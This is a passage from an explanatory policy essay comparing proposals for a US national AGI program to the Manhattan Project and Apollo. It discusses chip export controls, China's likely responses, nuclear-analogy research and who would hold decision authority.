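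China's main weakness is its supply of advanced chips. DeepSeek's chief executive has called American export controls the company's biggest constraint. Chessen and Martell agree that the controls give the United States a clear advantage in computing power, though China can partly compensate with many older chips and more efficient methods. China is much stronger in electricity. It was building 29 of the 65 nuclear reactors under construction worldwide when the Harrises wrote, and Chessen and Martell say it is adding power generation five times as fast as the United States.

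If China is far behind and can't buy enough chips, it has less hope of winning an open race against an American crash program. It might then be more tempted to steal from the program or sabotage it. Washington hasn't consistently protected its lead in chips. It has loosened its export controls several times, for example by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China under certain conditions.

China would most likely respond to an American program by spying more, giving Chinese AI companies more state money, and quietly obstructing access to supplies it controls. An armed attack is much less likely, at least until one country seems about to get something the other could never match. An American program might also lead China to start racing for AGI, which its critics say it is already doing. Because Trump ordered agencies to call ordinary AI "super intelligence," foreign analysts now have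 to work out which American superintelligence programs are real.

### Is the bomb the right comparison?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 academic works that apply nuclear history to AI, on subjects from early development to treaties and domestic safety rules. It finds that the lessons can be useful even though the technologies are very different, which seems right as long as people say which lesson they mean.

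The comparison with the Manhattan Project is weakest on how AI is developed. Daniel Poneman, deputy energy secretary under President Obama, points out in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024) that the people, inventions and money behind AI are mostly in private companies, so governments have already missed the chance to monopolize its development.

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), published in *War on the Rocks*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, but finds one partly useful for thinking about who decides. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually help people harm millions. The analogy is limited because the harm from a model depends on what a great many users do with it after its release, and nuclear weapons have no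 equivalent of a public release.

Gibbons notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons, and that some other nuclear powers require more than one person to agree. This is a problem for those who support a Manhattan Project because they distrust company chief executives. Putting AGI under the president would replace one person's judgment with another's unless Congress also required a second person's approval. The rules would be harder to write than those for missiles, because a launch order involves a couple of decisions, such as where to aim and whether to fire, whereas the operator of a superintelligence could ask it for almost anything.

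The wartime project also continued after its original purpose was gone. Klare (2025) writes in *The Nation* that leaders at Los Alamos sped up their work after Germany surrendered. An AGI program with hundreds of billions of dollars and thousands of staff might likewise continue for another reason if it became clear that China wasn't racing.

### Would Apollo be better?

Matt Chessen, a former diplomat at RAND, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, want a national program modeled on the moon landing rather than the Manhattan Project. Like Dean Ball, they expect AGI to be useful in almost every field. A country would then gain most by spreading AI through its economy, and secrecy would get in the way.

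They also worry that a secret military AGI project could damage public trust in AI. By their count, nuclear power has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, yet its association with the bomb helped make the public afraid of it. They propose an open, civilian alternative that would pay for AI education, help for small businesses, new energy, safety research, shared data, and technical approaches that companies neglect. It would also include diplomacy to keep competition with China from becoming a military race.

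Much of this is sensible, and some of it resembles the Genesis Mission, but the plan is less like Apollo than its name suggests. Apollo had one goal that everyone understood, and people could see on television whether it had succeeded. Chessen and Martell propose seven lines of work with no obvious end point, which is closer to a broad technology policy than to a single project like Apollo. Apollo was also a race against a rival, and NASA ran it.

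Calling the program Apollo rather than Manhattan might reassure China less than supporters of the name hope. The Soviet Union could tolerate losing the race to the moon because the landing did not affect its missiles. China could likewise tolerate coming second if AGI turned out to be a general-purpose technology that spread gradually. But if AGI quickly led to a system that could disarm China, Beijing would have the same reason to stop the program whatever Americans called it.
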